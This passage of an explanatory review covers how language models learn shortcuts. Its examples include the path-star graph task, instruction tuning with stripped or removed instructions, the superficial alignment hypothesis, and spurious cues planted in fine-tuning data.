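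Bachmann and Nagarajan checked for the cheat by giving the model a randomly chosen neighbour of the start as its first step and letting it continue. With ten arms, this node is on the wrong arm nine times out of ten, yet GPT-2 large followed that arm to the end in 99.8% of cases. A model that could plan might do the same, because no edge leads back to the start. The test therefore shows only that the models had learned the lookup, while their near-chance accuracy on the first node shows that they had not learned to use the goal.

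Accumulating errors can't explain the failure either. Given the correct first node, GPT-Mini stayed accurate on paths of up to 40 nodes.

Writing the path backwards solved the problem almost completely. The model then predicts 4, 9, 3, 7, and each node after the first is the only one that leads directly to the node before it in the answer. In the results Bachmann and Nagarajan report for this test, all three models scored above 96% on every graph with ten arms or fewer. So the models could learn the backward steps when each step was a separate target.

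### Teacherless training

Another way to stop the cheat is to hide the correct answer from the input. Teacherless training replaces the revealed answer tokens with copies of one dummy token, written $\ast$ here, and still scores the model on the real path:

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_{i=1}^{n} \log P_\theta(r_i \mid p, \ast, \dots, \ast).$$

In the example above, the model has to predict 9 from the prompt alone, without seeing 3, so it can no longer look up the next edge from a revealed node. After training, it still gets dummy tokens in place of its own earlier output.

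With this change, GPT-2 large went from chance to nearly perfect on four of the six graph shapes tested. It scored zero on the graph with the longest arms and on the graph with the most arms. GPT-Mini succeeded only on the smallest graph, and Mamba on none. In most of the failures, the models couldn't fit even the training data, so removing the cheat made success possible but also made the task much harder to learn.

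With teacherless training on graphs with five arms, GPT-2 large became accurate on the later nodes before the first node, as we would expect if it found the node next to the goal and then worked backwards. The intermediate nodes were useful because the model had to work out each of them from the prompt, whereas under teacher forcing they had taught it only to look up edges.

### Why the first node is so hard

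Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that the cheat does harm by using up the supervision from later nodes that could have helped the model learn the first one. To test whether the cheat instead leads the model to a bad solution that it then can't leave, they removed all the other targets and trained GPT-2 large on the first node alone. It still scored 50.2% on the smallest two-armed graphs and 18.9% with five arms, so the first node is hard to learn in isolation.

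They explain the difficulty as a search through combinations. Suppose a model can choose each step from a set $C$ of candidate routines, such as finding a node in the edge list and returning whatever stands a certain number of positions before it. To get from the goal to the first node, the model has to chain $l$ routines together. If even one is wrong, the chain ends at an arbitrary node, and the prediction is no better than if all of them were wrong. Training on the first node alone therefore doesn't reward a partly correct chain, and the learner has to search on the order of $|C|^l$ combinations for the one that works, or 10,000 with ten candidates and four steps.

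This argument assumes that the model hasn't learned the steps in earlier training, that the paths are fairly long, and that the graphs vary too much for the model to memorise all the arrangements. Most importantly, it assumes that the model has no preference for using the same routine at every step. Path-finding repeats the same step throughout, so a learner that favoured repetition would have ten chains to try instead of 10,000. Bachmann and Nagarajan acknowledge this exception and describe their case as empirical and conceptual, without a formal proof. The argument makes the failure plausible for this task, but it doesn't establish that gradient descent must fail.

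### A shortcut that fails on familiar data

McCoy and colleagues had to build a special test set to expose BERT's reliance on word overlap. In the graph task, new graphs from the training distribution are enough to expose the shortcut, because the previous node is always on the correct path during training but is the model's own guess in use.

This shortcut does not depend on the wording of the prompt. If we list the edges in a different order, the correct answer stays the same and the model is no worse at following an arm. If we change the goal from 4 to 8, the whole path after the start should change, but the model still picks an arm at random, so it fails the half of the two-way test that changes the meaning. Rephrasing the training prompts would not fix this, because the model gets the later nodes from the revealed answer.

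Bachmann and Nagarajan argue that more data can't remove the cheat, because the lookup works on every graph. In *How Transformers Learn to Plan via Multi-Token Prediction*, Huang, Zhou and colleagues (2026) found the same 50% accuracy on graphs with two arms of five nodes at every training set size they tried. The same models reached 100% with half a million examples when trained to predict one further token ahead.

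With an unlimited supply of training graphs, a model that ignored the goal would still have a loss of ln 2 on the first node. It could not lower that loss by memorising graphs, so the best next-token predictor would have to solve the task. Whether gradient descent finds that predictor depends on details of the task that have little to do with the cheat.

### When next-token training does solve it

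The original setup makes the task harder than it needs to be. *Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (2025), which proposes a different training objective, attributes some of the disagreement between papers to the data. Bachmann and Nagarajan use a fixed set of 200,000 graphs, which the model can memorise, whereas some researchers generate new graphs for every batch.

Frydenlund (2024), in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-Star Task for Language Models*, showed that models could learn the task with teacher forcing in alternative settings, and argued that part of the difficulty comes from how the prompt represents the graph. One of his changes was to train on the same graph with several goals. Only the goal changes between these examples, so it alone can explain why the paths differ.

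In a follow-up, *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) tested whether preventing the cheat was necessary. He trained small eight-layer transformers on 100 million fresh graphs. They still failed when the edges were fully shuffled, even on graphs of nine nodes. He then changed the task in several ways. Masking or replacing some of the revealed answer tokens worked on small graphs, as the theory of the cheat predicts. But other changes worked even though they left the whole correct answer visible to the model.

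In one of them, the prompt named a random node on the correct arm instead of always naming its end, and the model still had to write the whole arm. In the earlier example, the model can find the first node by copying the named node if it is 3, taking one step back if it is 9, or taking two steps back if it is 4. The model learns from the easier cases the steps it needs for the harder ones, even though it can still use the lookup for every later node. Training on arms of several lengths at once also worked, for the same reason.

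Frydenlund concludes that the models need a way to learn the task in smaller parts, and that blocking the cheat helps only because it happens to provide one. His results fit the exponential-search argument quite well, since that argument assumes the learner gets no help with the intermediate steps. They count against the broader claim that next-token training is unsuited to planning, because the same kind of training succeeded after minor changes to the examples.

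Another of his experiments gives reason to doubt that planning is the hard part. Models had to list the first and last node of each arm before they wrote the path. They learned to list the first nodes in the right order but mostly failed to match them with the right last nodes, and only 4 of 80 runs learned the task. Following an arm from a known first node involves no choice, so the difficulty seems to lie in chaining several lookups inside the network without writing down the results.

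None of Frydenlund's methods worked reliably as the arms became longer or more numerous. When he tried random goal nodes in a setup close to the original one, only 3 of 20 runs succeeded. This may explain why some other researchers reported that random goal nodes didn't work.

Huang and colleagues trained models on binary trees in which every node before the end has two children, so the previous node never determines the next one and the cheat is unavailable. Next-token training learned this task, and it improved with more data and larger models. Huang and colleagues take this as evidence that the cheat matters. The result fits Frydenlund's explanation equally well, because the last choices on a tree are shorter versions of the first. Near the end of the path, the model only has to identify which of two children is the goal. Training to predict several tokens still did better in most settings,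 so the cheat can't account for the whole difference between the objectives.

Trainin, Abend and colleagues (2026), in *Discrete Diffusion Models Exploit Asymmetry to Solve Lookahead Planning Tasks*, got next-token models to learn the original star task from fresh graphs without changing the graphs or goals. They allowed up to 50 million examples and counted a model as successful when it wrote more than 95% of the test paths correctly on ten consecutive checks. The number of examples the next-token models needed rose steeply with the size of the graph. It rose much more slowly for models that could fill in the path in any order, which learned to work back from the goal.

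Unlike Bachmann and Nagarajan, who masked the prompt tokens, Trainin and colleagues included them in the loss. They report that masking greatly increased the number of examples required and that the gradients from the prompt were critical for next-token models. This is probably because predicting the edge list trains a model to track which edges share a node, which it must do to trace an arm. In this task at least, masking the prompt makes it harder for a model to learn to use it.

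Next-token training can work on much larger graphs when the graph never changes. Noroozizadeh, Nagarajan and colleagues (2025), in *Deep sequence models tend to memorize geometrically; it is unclear why*, trained models to memorise a single large star from examples that each named a node and one of its neighbours. The path-finding prompt contained only the goal, so the model had to recall the graph from its parameters. Next-token training succeeded on graphs with tens of thousands of nodes. After training on 75% of the paths, models predicted the first node with up to 100% accuracy for goals whose full paths they had never seen. They could do this even when they were trained to predict only the first node of each path.

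By the exponential-search argument, that should have been extremely hard, because it meant combining as many as ten steps. Noroozizadeh and colleagues found that the models' embeddings, the vectors that represent each node, placed the first and last nodes of an arm close together. A simple lookup table of edges would not have done this. The models could then find the first node in one step by choosing the neighbour of the start most similar to the goal. When the experimenters froze the embeddings to prevent this arrangement, the models failed.

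This narrows the exponential-search argument, which assumed a chain of discrete steps. The original problem remains, and Noroozizadeh and colleagues reproduced it in the same paper. In the fixed graph, node 4 is always on the same arm, so its embedding can encode that arm. In the original task, node 4's position can change from one prompt to the next, so the model has to work it out each time. An instruction about a new document is closer to the original task, because the relevant facts are in the prompt and change between prompts.

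### When the revealed text is sometimes wrong

All the path-finding models trained on revealed text that was perfectly reliable, apart from those whose answer tokens Frydenlund deliberately masked or replaced. Wang, Alazali and Zhong (2026), in *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?*, varied its reliability in a small arithmetic task. Each example contains a problem, one line of working and an answer, such as

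$$2 \times 9 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 18 - 19 \;\rightarrow\; 96.$$

The arithmetic is modulo 97, so −1 becomes 96. When a model predicts the answer, it can compute it from the problem in two operations or from the line of working in one. With clean data, both methods always give the right answer, so they have the same loss.

Wang and colleagues trained three-layer transformers on two million examples. To test which method a model used, they replaced the 18 in the working with a random number and checked whether the answer changed to match. With clean data, it almost always did, because the models had learned to compute the answer from the working and disregard the problem at that point. Wang and colleagues call this faithful reasoning, because the working determines the answer. Like the edge lookup in the star graph, this method uses visible text in place of the prompt. It is harmless in the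 arithmetic task because the model has also learned to write the working correctly, whereas in the star task the model had never learned to produce the node that everything else depended on.

They then corrupted some of the training data, replacing a number in the problem with probability $\varepsilon_1$ and the first number in the working with probability $\varepsilon_2$. The final answer stayed correct for the original problem. When $\varepsilon_2$ was low, the models continued to rely on the working. When $\varepsilon_2$ exceeded a threshold that depended on $\varepsilon_1$, the models still wrote a line of working but computed the answer from the problem, and altering the working made little difference to the answer.

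When the problem and the working disagree, the better guide is roughly whichever contains less noise, so an ideal predictor would also switch to favouring the problem once the noise in the working, $\varepsilon_2$, exceeded the noise in the problem, $\varepsilon_1$. The trained models switched later. Over some range of noise, they preferred the working even though the problem predicted the answer better, probably because one operation is easier to learn than two. When Wang and colleagues added a third operation to the problem, which made the answer harder to compute directly, the models relied on the working even more.

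On this view, how much a model relies on the prompt depends on how reliable the later text is and how much computation it saves. Noise in the working made the models skip it, even though the problem itself contained no better clues to the answer than before. The same effect may partly explain why replacing revealed nodes with random ones helped Frydenlund's models. Once the previous node is sometimes wrong, looking up its edge no longer always predicts the next node, so the goal becomes useful again.

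### From graphs to natural instructions

Many ordinary responses resemble the paths in that a model needs the instruction mostly for the first few words. Suppose the instruction is to turn down a job applicant politely. Once the letter has begun "Unfortunately", the rest is much easier to predict, and a model could write most of it from the opening alone.

But the first word of a rejection letter is easy to learn, because "turn down" goes with "Unfortunately" fairly directly and the loss on that one token is enough to teach the connection. The first node of a path in the graph task is hard to learn because it depends on a chain of hidden steps whose results appear only later in the answer. The closest equivalent in natural text is an answer that gives its conclusion before the working. If a user asks whether 91 is prime, the response might be "No, because it equals 7 × 13". The model has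 to find the factors, or already know the answer, before it writes "No". Writing the working first would avoid this problem, as reversing the path did in the graph task.

Bachmann and Nagarajan found some evidence of a similar effect in three-digit addition, where a leading digit also gives some information about the digits after it. GPT-Mini learned addition from fewer examples with teacherless training than with teacher forcing, and from fewer still when it wrote the digits in reverse order. They also suggest that models trained on novels may learn to explain plot twists without learning to plan them, because the earlier events are already in the context when the model predicts the explanation. They did not test this, and they say it is unclear whether the failure extends to ordinary text generation.

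Frydenlund is more sceptical, arguing that models fail the star task because of peculiarities that most complex tasks don't share, and that graph search is a poor stand-in for other kinds of search. Natural text contains problems of many sizes, so a model trains on short versions of a task as well as long ones. Words also have stable meanings, unlike the node labels, which the experimenters assign at random in every graph. Both differences should make it easier for a pretrained model to learn what an instruction requires.

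Experiments on practical tasks have not yet settled how common the cheat is. In *Soft Teacher Forcing*, Fahes, Schmid and Arnab (2026) fine-tuned seven language models on worked solutions to school mathematics problems, blending each revealed token with the model's own prediction for that position. Accuracy on GSM8K, a standard set of such problems, was 2.1 to 4.1 percentage points higher than with ordinary teacher forcing. The gain shows that fully revealed answers are not always the best training input, but it doesn't show that the models had been cheating, since the blend also exposes them to their own uncertainty and may simply reduce overfitting. To find the cheat in instruction tuning, researchers would need to show that a model predicts later parts of a response well from the earlier parts, but that the instruction's meaning has little effect on how the model begins the response.

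## Fine-tuning with the instructions altered or removed

Instruction tuning makes a model far better at answering requests. To test whether this improvement comes from learning what the training instructions mean, researchers can tune one copy of a pretrained model on normal data and another on the same responses, with the instructions stripped of their content, made wrong or removed. If both copies improve equally, the improvement did not come from learning the content of those instructions.

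### Irrelevant and misleading prompts

Webson and Pavlick (2021) made an early comparison of this kind in *Do Prompt-Based Models Really Understand the Meaning of Their Prompts?*, using natural language inference, the task on which BERT had relied on word overlap. They wrote more than 30 templates, the words surrounding the premise and the hypothesis. Instructive templates asked whether the premise supported the hypothesis, with wording such as "Are we justified in saying". Misleading templates asked a different question, such as whether the text was sports news. Irrelevant templates added a remark about boiling bonito flakes for too long, and null templates added nothing.

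The experimenters trained most of the models on sets of 4 to 256 labelled examples, but gave GPT-3, which has 175 billion parameters, its examples in the prompt. All the models did about as well with irrelevant templates as with instructive ones. Misleading templates gave mixed results, and null templates mostly did much worse, so the models weren't simply ignoring the extra words. The choice of answer words mattered more than the template. With 32 training examples, swapping the meanings of "yes" and "no" lowered the median accuracy of ALBERT, a small model, by 22 points.

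The labelled examples probably explain a lot of this, because a model given 32 pairs with their answers needs an instruction less. The tests without examples are more informative. Only the instruction-tuned models, the T0 family, clearly beat chance on these. T0++, the version trained on the most datasets, did better with instructive templates than with any other kind, as it should have. But it scored 78% when the template asked whether the text was grammatical, the same as with a proper instruction. All the sentences were grammatical, so a model that answered the grammar question would have scored only 52.7%. T0++ therefore failed the half of the two-way test that changes the meaning, at least for this template.

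### Stripped definitions and wrong examples

In *Do Models Really Learn to Follow Instructions?*, Kung and Peng (2023) altered the instruction-tuning data. They used NatInst-V2, a collection of more than 800 English tasks, each with a written definition and worked examples. They trained a T5 model with 770 million parameters on 756 of the tasks and tested it on 119 others. The model is very small by current standards, but the experiment influenced much of the later work.

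In one task, the model reads a story with two possible middles and has to choose the one that makes the story incoherent. Kung and Peng reduced the task's definition to "Label: 1. Label: 2.", which leaves out whether to choose the sensible middle or the senseless one. For tasks with free-form answers, they deleted the definition. Models trained and tested with these stripped definitions did almost as well as those trained and tested with the originals, whether they had 10 training examples per task or 800. The same change to the training of the 3-billion-parameter T0 lowered its overall score only from 61.93 to 60.69.

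But the T5 prompts also contained two correct worked examples, which could have shown the model what to do. So Kung and Peng ran another experiment that kept the definition but gave one worked example with a wrong answer in the right format. With up to 50 training instances per task, models trained on wrong examples did nearly as well as models trained on correct ones. At 200 instances, correct examples gave slightly better results.

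To find out where the improvement came from, they compared the tuned model with random guessing among the valid labels of each classification task. The last column below shows the share of answers that were correct divided by the share that were valid labels.

| | Gives a valid label | Correct | Correct among valid labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 27% | 12.78% | 47% |
| After tuning on one instance per task | 97% | 43% | 44% |
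| Random guessing among valid labels | 100% | 42.6% | 42.6% |

Training on one instance per task more than tripled the score, entirely because the model gave valid labels more often. Its valid answers were no more accurate than before. With 200 instances per task, the score rose to 52%, so the model eventually learned more than the list of labels.

Other results in the same paper suggest that tuned models do use their instructions. When Kung and Peng put wrong worked examples into the prompt at test time, scores fell for every model, including the one trained on wrong examples. That model had learned to use the example in its prompt even though doing so wouldn't have helped it during tuning. For the model trained on correct examples, scores fell most on analogies such as "soda : can. water : ?".

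They also tested Alpaca, a version of the 7-billion-parameter model LLaMA tuned on 52,000 varied instructions. Stripping the definitions at test time lowered its score on free-form tasks from 44.40 to 34.80, so Alpaca did use the written definitions. On classification tasks, where the stripped definition still listed the labels, its score fell only from 45.08 to 41.66. LLaMA models trained directly on NatInst-V2 scored only about three points lower on either kind of task when the definitions were stripped in both training and testing. Training had raised their classification score from 4.40 to 59.19 with the original definitions and to 56.61 with the stripped ones.

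Kung and Peng concluded that much of the benefit of instruction tuning could come from superficial patterns such as the output format. They acknowledged that pretrained models might already understand instructions to some degree, a possibility they had not studied.

### Training on responses alone

Kung and Peng's stripped models had no definitions at test time either, so the experiment could not show whether those models would have followed one. Response tuning tests this by removing the instructions during training and restoring them afterwards.

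Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, trained two 7-billion-parameter models, Llama-2 and OLMo, on only the responses from LIMA, a dataset of 1,030 carefully chosen instruction-response pairs. They compared each model with a version trained on the full pairs, using another language model as the judge and correcting for its preference for longer answers. Equal quality would give a win rate of 50%. Trained on responses alone, Llama-2 had a win rate of 43.3% and OLMo 43.7%, compared with 2.4% and 4.7% without any tuning.

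A little under 10% of LIMA's responses begin by restating the question, which reveals the instruction, but rewriting them barely changed OLMo's win rate. The labels for "user" and "assistant" in the chat format didn't explain the result either, since Llama-2 still won 41.8% of the time with the meaningless labels A and B.

Hewitt and colleagues suggest that the models had already learned during pretraining which responses go with which instructions. They compared the probability Llama-2 gave to an instruction's real response with the probability it gave to a response written for a different instruction. The real response was more probable 80.4% of the time before instruction tuning and 77.4% after. For OLMo, the figures were 74.5% before and 74.3% after.

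An untuned model can rank responses this well and still not answer, because it gives most of its probability to text that isn't a response at all. Suppose that after "Give me a recipe for tiramisu" it gives a probability of 0.90 to a further request such as "Give me a recipe for cake", 0.09 to a tiramisu recipe and 0.01 to an answer to some other question. If tuning teaches it only that a response comes next, the 0.90 disappears and the rest scales up, so the tiramisu recipe now has a probability of 0.09 / 0.10, or 0.9. In general, if $S$ is the set of texts that look like responses, $i$ is the instruction and $r$ is a response in $S$, then

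$$P_{\text{tuned}}(r \mid i) = \frac{P_{\text{base}}(r \mid i)}{P_{\text{base}}(S \mid i)}.$$

The ratio between the probabilities of any two responses stays the same as it was after pretraining. Real fine-tuning is more complicated than this, but the formula shows how a model could learn to answer instructions from data that contain no instructions.

*Revealing the Inherent Instructability of Pre-Trained Language Models* extended the result to four newer models and three datasets. In its tests, human raters accepted 90% of the responses from a response-tuned Gemma-2 with 9 billion parameters and 84% from the 2-billion version, averaged over the datasets. They rejected about 94% of the responses from the untuned 9-billion model. When raters compared response-tuned and instruction-tuned versions of Llama-3.1-8B, they called 72% to 82% of the pairs a tie and mostly preferred the instruction-tuned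 version in the rest. The preferred answers often had a format better suited to the request, so training with instructions had taught the model, among other things, which format goes with which kind of request.

The same study mixed refusals into the training responses without the harmful requests that had prompted them. The models then refused new harmful requests nearly as often as models trained on requests paired with refusals, though they needed more examples. They were not much more likely to refuse harmless requests. The gap on harmful requests was bigger for OLMo, which refused 68% of one set after training on refusals alone and 97% after training on the pairs. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because many of the refusals mention what they are refusing, such as violence towards animals, which reveals part of the missing request.

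A more extreme version replaced the responses with news excerpts rewritten in a friendly tone. The excerpts don't answer any question, but a Llama-3.1-8B model trained on them could still explain how bees make honey.

### Training on a single task

Response tuning suggests that a model needs to see the right kind of response. To check, Hewitt and colleagues trained models on data from a single task, where the responses have the wrong form for almost any other request. These are the win rates against a normally instruction-tuned model, in percent:

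| Training data | Llama-2-7B | OLMo-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4 | 4.7 |
| LIMA responses without instructions | 43.3 | 43.7 |
| School mathematics solutions | 23.7 | 30.3 |
| Poems | 22.9 | 21.9 |
| Recipes | 14.6 | 21.5 |
| Short Python programs | 16.9 | 10.4 |
| Chess games | 2.1 | 6.3 |

The poetry model sometimes answered in prose, as it did when asked how the US states got their names. The mathematics model gave mostly ordinary answers but tended to end them with four hash signs and a number, the format its training solutions use for the final result. The chess model replied to almost everything with a chess game.

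The chess model is a clear case of a format shortcut, and the stray hash signs are a milder one. Hewitt and colleagues think the chess model went wrong partly because nearly all chess games begin with one of a few moves. A model can learn to predict such an opening with confidence whatever the prompt, and once it has written "1. e4", a chess game is the natural continuation. Poems and mathematics solutions begin in many more ways, so a model trained on them is less likely to settle on one opening.

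Hewitt and colleagues then got a similar improvement without any training. They multiplied the untuned Llama-2's probabilities by those of a hand-written program with three rules. The rules made ending the response more likely as it got longer, discouraged repeated tokens, and raised or lowered the probabilities of 15 words and symbols by fixed amounts. The combination won 24.4% of comparisons against the instruction-tuned model. Removing any one rule lowered the win rate to between 10.4% and 16.3%. None of the rules depends on the instruction, so any match between the request and the answer had to come from the pretrained model.

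### Two readings of the same result

Kung and Peng's main comparison fits two explanations. Tuning may teach a model what answers look like, so that it produces that form with little regard for the instruction. Alternatively, pretraining may have already taught the model to match responses to instructions, and tuning draws out this ability by making the model likely to respond.

Under both explanations, spoiling the training instructions should do little harm. A model that learns only the form of answers would not have used good instructions, and a model that already understands instructions has little to learn from them. We therefore can't tell from equal scores which explanation is right. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) cites Kung and Peng in support of the view, which it calls dominant, that tuning draws out existing abilities. Kung and Peng, however, had presented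 their result as a warning about guessing and output formats.

The experiments that restore the instructions at test time give stronger evidence. A model that ignored its instructions could not produce a tiramisu recipe on request, so response tuning and the three-rule program make it very unlikely that the models in those experiments had learned only the form of a response. These results support the view that pretraining supplied most of the match between instruction and response.

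These results don't show whether the models were using the content of the instruction or its wording. A model could give a good answer to "How do bees make honey?" by picking up "bees" and "honey" and writing the usual paragraph about them. The ranking test has the same weakness, because a response to a randomly chosen instruction is usually about a different subject, so a model can reject it on that basis alone. A harder test would compare lists sorted from youngest to oldest with lists sorted from oldest to youngest.

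Ordinary instruction tuning may still change how a model uses instructions. Removing the instructions shows that a model can do without them in training, but not what it learns when they are present. For instance, a model tuned on instruction-response pairs might learn a misleading link between a sentence pattern in the instructions and an answer. Response tuning can't teach such a link because it includes no instructions. Two models with similar win rates could therefore have different shortcuts.

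### The claim that alignment tuning is superficial

LIMA (Zhou et al., 2023) makes the general version of this argument. Its superficial alignment hypothesis holds that a model learns almost all its knowledge and abilities in pretraining. Alignment, meaning tuning the model to respond helpfully to users, teaches it "which subdistribution of formats should be used when interacting with users". Zhou and colleagues supported this by showing that fine-tuning on about 1,000 examples could turn a pretrained model into a good assistant.

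Critics replied that the hypothesis is incomplete, because performance on many tasks keeps improving with much more tuning data. Vergara-Browne, Patil and colleagues (2026), in *Operationalising the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis via Task Complexity*, trace the dispute to undefined words such as "knowledge" and "capabilities". They propose to measure instead how much extra information a model needs to reach a given score:

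$$C(T_\delta \mid \theta) = \min_{P}\{\operatorname{len}(P) : \operatorname{score}_T(P_\theta) \geq \delta\}.$$

Here $T$ is a task, $\delta$ is the score to reach, and $P_\theta$ is a program that can call a model with parameters $\theta$. The program's length includes any training data, added weights or prompts it contains, but not the model itself. The hypothesis is that many hard tasks need only a short program once a pretrained model is available.

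No one can compute the shortest program length exactly, so Vergara-Browne and colleagues looked for short programs that worked, using models of 3 to 32 billion parameters. For some tasks, 151 kilobytes was enough for strong performance. But getting the best scores from a model that had only been pretrained could take megabytes or even gigabytes, and post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining) cut that by several orders of magnitude. So Zhou and colleagues were right that a little information can be enough for strong performance, but post-training also contributes much more than that, as their critics argued. However, the measure counts only scores, so it can't distinguish a short program that triggers a shortcut from one that triggers the intended rule if both score the same.

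Other recent work also treats the claim as a matter of degree. *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training* (2026) argues that supervised tuning can either elicit capabilities or create them, since good enough demonstrations may teach a model behavior it would not have produced otherwise. *Represented but misread* (2026) reports that post-training changed weights in the models' early layers and affected how the models use the accompanying text to answer a question. Post-training also changed the quality of the models' judgements, not just the format, although the study still supports the hypothesis as it applies to how the models represent the text.

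### Larger models

None of these studies instruction-tuned a model of more than 9 billion parameters with the instructions emptied or removed. In the nearest experiment on larger models, Alajrami, Tan and Aletras (*Fine-Tuning on Noisy Instructions*, 2025) tuned models of up to 72 billion parameters on about 123,000 examples with damaged instructions. They deleted common words such as "the", or deleted, shuffled, replaced, inserted or misspelled about a quarter of the words.

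Llama-3.1-70B scored 75.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test, before tuning. It scored 78.1% after tuning on intact instructions and 78.6% after tuning on data where every instruction was damaged. Qwen-2.5-72B's score barely changed, whichever data it was tuned on. These results are weak evidence about what models learn from tuning, because tuning improved the scores so little and most of the damaged instructions were still understandable.

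Alajrami and colleagues also fine-tuned the smaller Llama-3.1-8B with the words of every instruction fully shuffled. On a set of difficult reasoning tasks, the untuned model did better than any of the tuned ones. But on TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, the share of answers that were both true and informative rose from 33.5% for the untuned model to 60.2% after tuning with intact instructions and 61.3% with fully shuffled ones.

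They suggest that the noise may push a model towards the core meaning of a task. But the TruthfulQA result would look the same if the model had learned only the style of careful answers, or had understood the questions before tuning. Shuffling also keeps every word, so most instructions can still be understood. For example, "paragraph following the Summarize" is still recognizable as a request for a summary.

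## Fine-tuning with a misleading cue planted in the data

Researchers study what a model learns from instructions by fine-tuning it on data where a cue and the content always agree, then testing it on examples where they disagree. Because the researchers choose the cue, they know what to look for, which they rarely do with a finished model.

### Separating a cue from the content

*Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) includes a simple case in which a model learns to judge whether restaurant reviews are positive. The experimenters filtered the training reviews so that every positive review mentioned ambiance and no negative review did. They then tested the model on the reviews they had removed.

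| | Positive review | Negative review |
|---|---|---|
| Mentions ambiance | Training | Test |
| Doesn't mention ambiance | Test | Training |

The training set had 4,038 reviews, and the test set had 4,279 counterexamples. A model that only checked for ambiance would get every training review right and every test review wrong.

Models pick up cues like this one. In *Inoculation Prompting* (2025), researchers fine-tuned Llama 3 8B Instruct on reviews where a mention of ambiance always went with a sentiment score of 3 or 4, then tested it on reviews where the link was reversed. It was less accurate on the test than a model trained on reviews without the link. The prompts contained tags naming the concepts in each review, which made the cue unusually easy to learn.

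The result depends on the task and the data. Other researchers planted cues in data for mathematical reasoning, instructions with constraints, and questions about documents, and varied the strength of the link from 10% to 90%. Their models often, but not always, did worse when the link was stronger.

A dataset can contain misleading cues that nobody planted. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes an automated search through 10,000 examples from the instruction-tuning data for Tulu 3, an open model. The search found that responses to maths prompts tended to include the phrase "I hope it is correct", presumably because of the way someone produced those responses. *Unsupervised Identification and Removal of Spurious Correlations During Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats this as a general pattern in which the process that generates the data introduces both the task and an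 accompanying feature, and ordinary fine-tuning gives the model no way to learn one without the other.

### Sentence patterns and subject areas

*Learning the Wrong Lessons* (Shaib, Suriyakumar and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed experiment on the wording of prompts. The cue was the sequence of parts of speech in a sentence. For example, "Where is Paris located?" has the pattern adverb, verb, proper noun, verb. A model could learn that the answer to a question with this pattern is a country, and then answer "France" to any question about Paris with the same pattern, regardless of its meaning.

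They built their training data from Wikipedia facts, each linking a subject, such as Paris, to an object, such as France. The facts covered 17 relations, including country, birthplace and genre, in four areas: places, people, organisations and creative works. They gave each relation, which they call a domain, a single part-of-speech pattern. Facts about countries might read "Paris is generally understood to have a fundamental association with France". Facts about genre used a different pattern, but their wording also showed only that the subject and object were related.

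In their definition, a pattern $\tau$ is spuriously predictive in a domain $d$ if it is much more common there than in the data as a whole:

$$P(\tau \mid d) \gg P(\tau).$$

Every example in a domain had the same pattern, so the link between domain and pattern was as strong as possible. The probability of the pattern given the domain, $P(\tau \mid d)$, was 1, while its overall probability, $P(\tau)$, would be about 0.06 if the 17 relations were equally common.

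Shaib and colleagues fine-tuned OLMo-2 models with 1, 7 and 13 billion parameters on 21,606 of these examples. They then tested five versions of each pattern, first with facts from the domain it belonged to and then with facts from another domain. The score is the share of prompts for which the model gave the original object. These are the results for the instruction-tuned 13-billion-parameter model, with illustrations based on the question about Paris:

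| Version | Illustration | Same domain | Another domain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | Where is Paris located? | 0.94 | 0.40 |
| Synonym | Whereabouts is Paris situated? | 0.93 | 0.42 |
| Antonym | Where is Paris undefined? | 0.93 | 0.56 |
| Disfluent | Quickly sit Paris clouded? | 0.13 | 0.24 |
| Paraphrase | Can you tell me where to find Paris? | 0.84 | 0.50 |

All the versions except the paraphrase keep the part-of-speech pattern. The antonym score in the second-last column is the clearest sign that the model isn't using the meaning. One antonym sentence was "Common ignorance suggests that Paris rarely connects to", which a model that used the meaning would have little reason to complete with "France". The 13-billion-parameter model gave the original object just as often with antonyms as with synonyms, so it failed the half of the two-way test that changes the meaning.

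On paraphrases in the same domain, the score rose with model size, from 0.53 to 0.75 to 0.84. But larger models did not avoid the drop when the pattern came from another domain. With exact wording, the score fell by 0.51, 0.41 and 0.54 for the three sizes. Versions of OLMo-2 without instruction tuning showed broadly the same results.

### Whether grammar was the cue

Shaib and colleagues conclude that the models had linked sentence patterns to domains, but the results for disfluent prompts don't fit well with the simplest version of this conclusion. "Quickly sit Paris clouded?" has the right parts of speech in the right order, so a model that relied on grammar alone should have answered "France" most of the time. The 13-billion-parameter model gave the original object for only 13% of such prompts, a lower percentage than when the pattern came from another domain.

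According to the paper's guide to interpreting these tests, a model that links sentence patterns to domains should score well on both antonyms and disfluent prompts in the same domain, while a model that links particular words to domains should score badly on both. The OLMo-2 models fit neither description, because they scored well on antonyms and badly on disfluent prompts. They had apparently learned to respond to familiar kinds of fluent sentences, and grammar was one part of what made those sentences familiar.

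Shaib and colleagues discuss memorised pairs as another possible explanation. A model that had only learned that "Paris" goes with "France" would also pass the antonym test. But it would answer "France" to disfluent prompts and to prompts with another domain's pattern too, and scores on those prompts were much lower. So memorisation can't explain the whole result, though it may explain some of the answers that were still correct after the pattern changed.

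The drop between domains is hard to interpret because all the training sentences were deliberately vague. Suppose the data contain a writer's birthplace, occupation and native language. If every sentence says only that the writer is "associated with" something, the pattern is the only part of the prompt that indicates which fact to give. An ideal predictor would therefore use it, as with the coloured digits. When Paris then appears in a sentence with the genre pattern, the model's training favours an answer other than a country.

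Shaib and colleagues also note that antonym scores fell less than synonym scores when the pattern changed, and suggest that the model may rely more on grammar when the meaning is less clear. The opposite seems more natural, since greater reliance on the pattern should make scores fall more when it changes.

The experiment is therefore good evidence that fine-tuning can teach a model to link a kind of answer to an arbitrary phrasing, and that the link can persist when the sentence's meaning is reversed. It is weaker evidence that grammar alone overrides meaning.

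### The same test on released models

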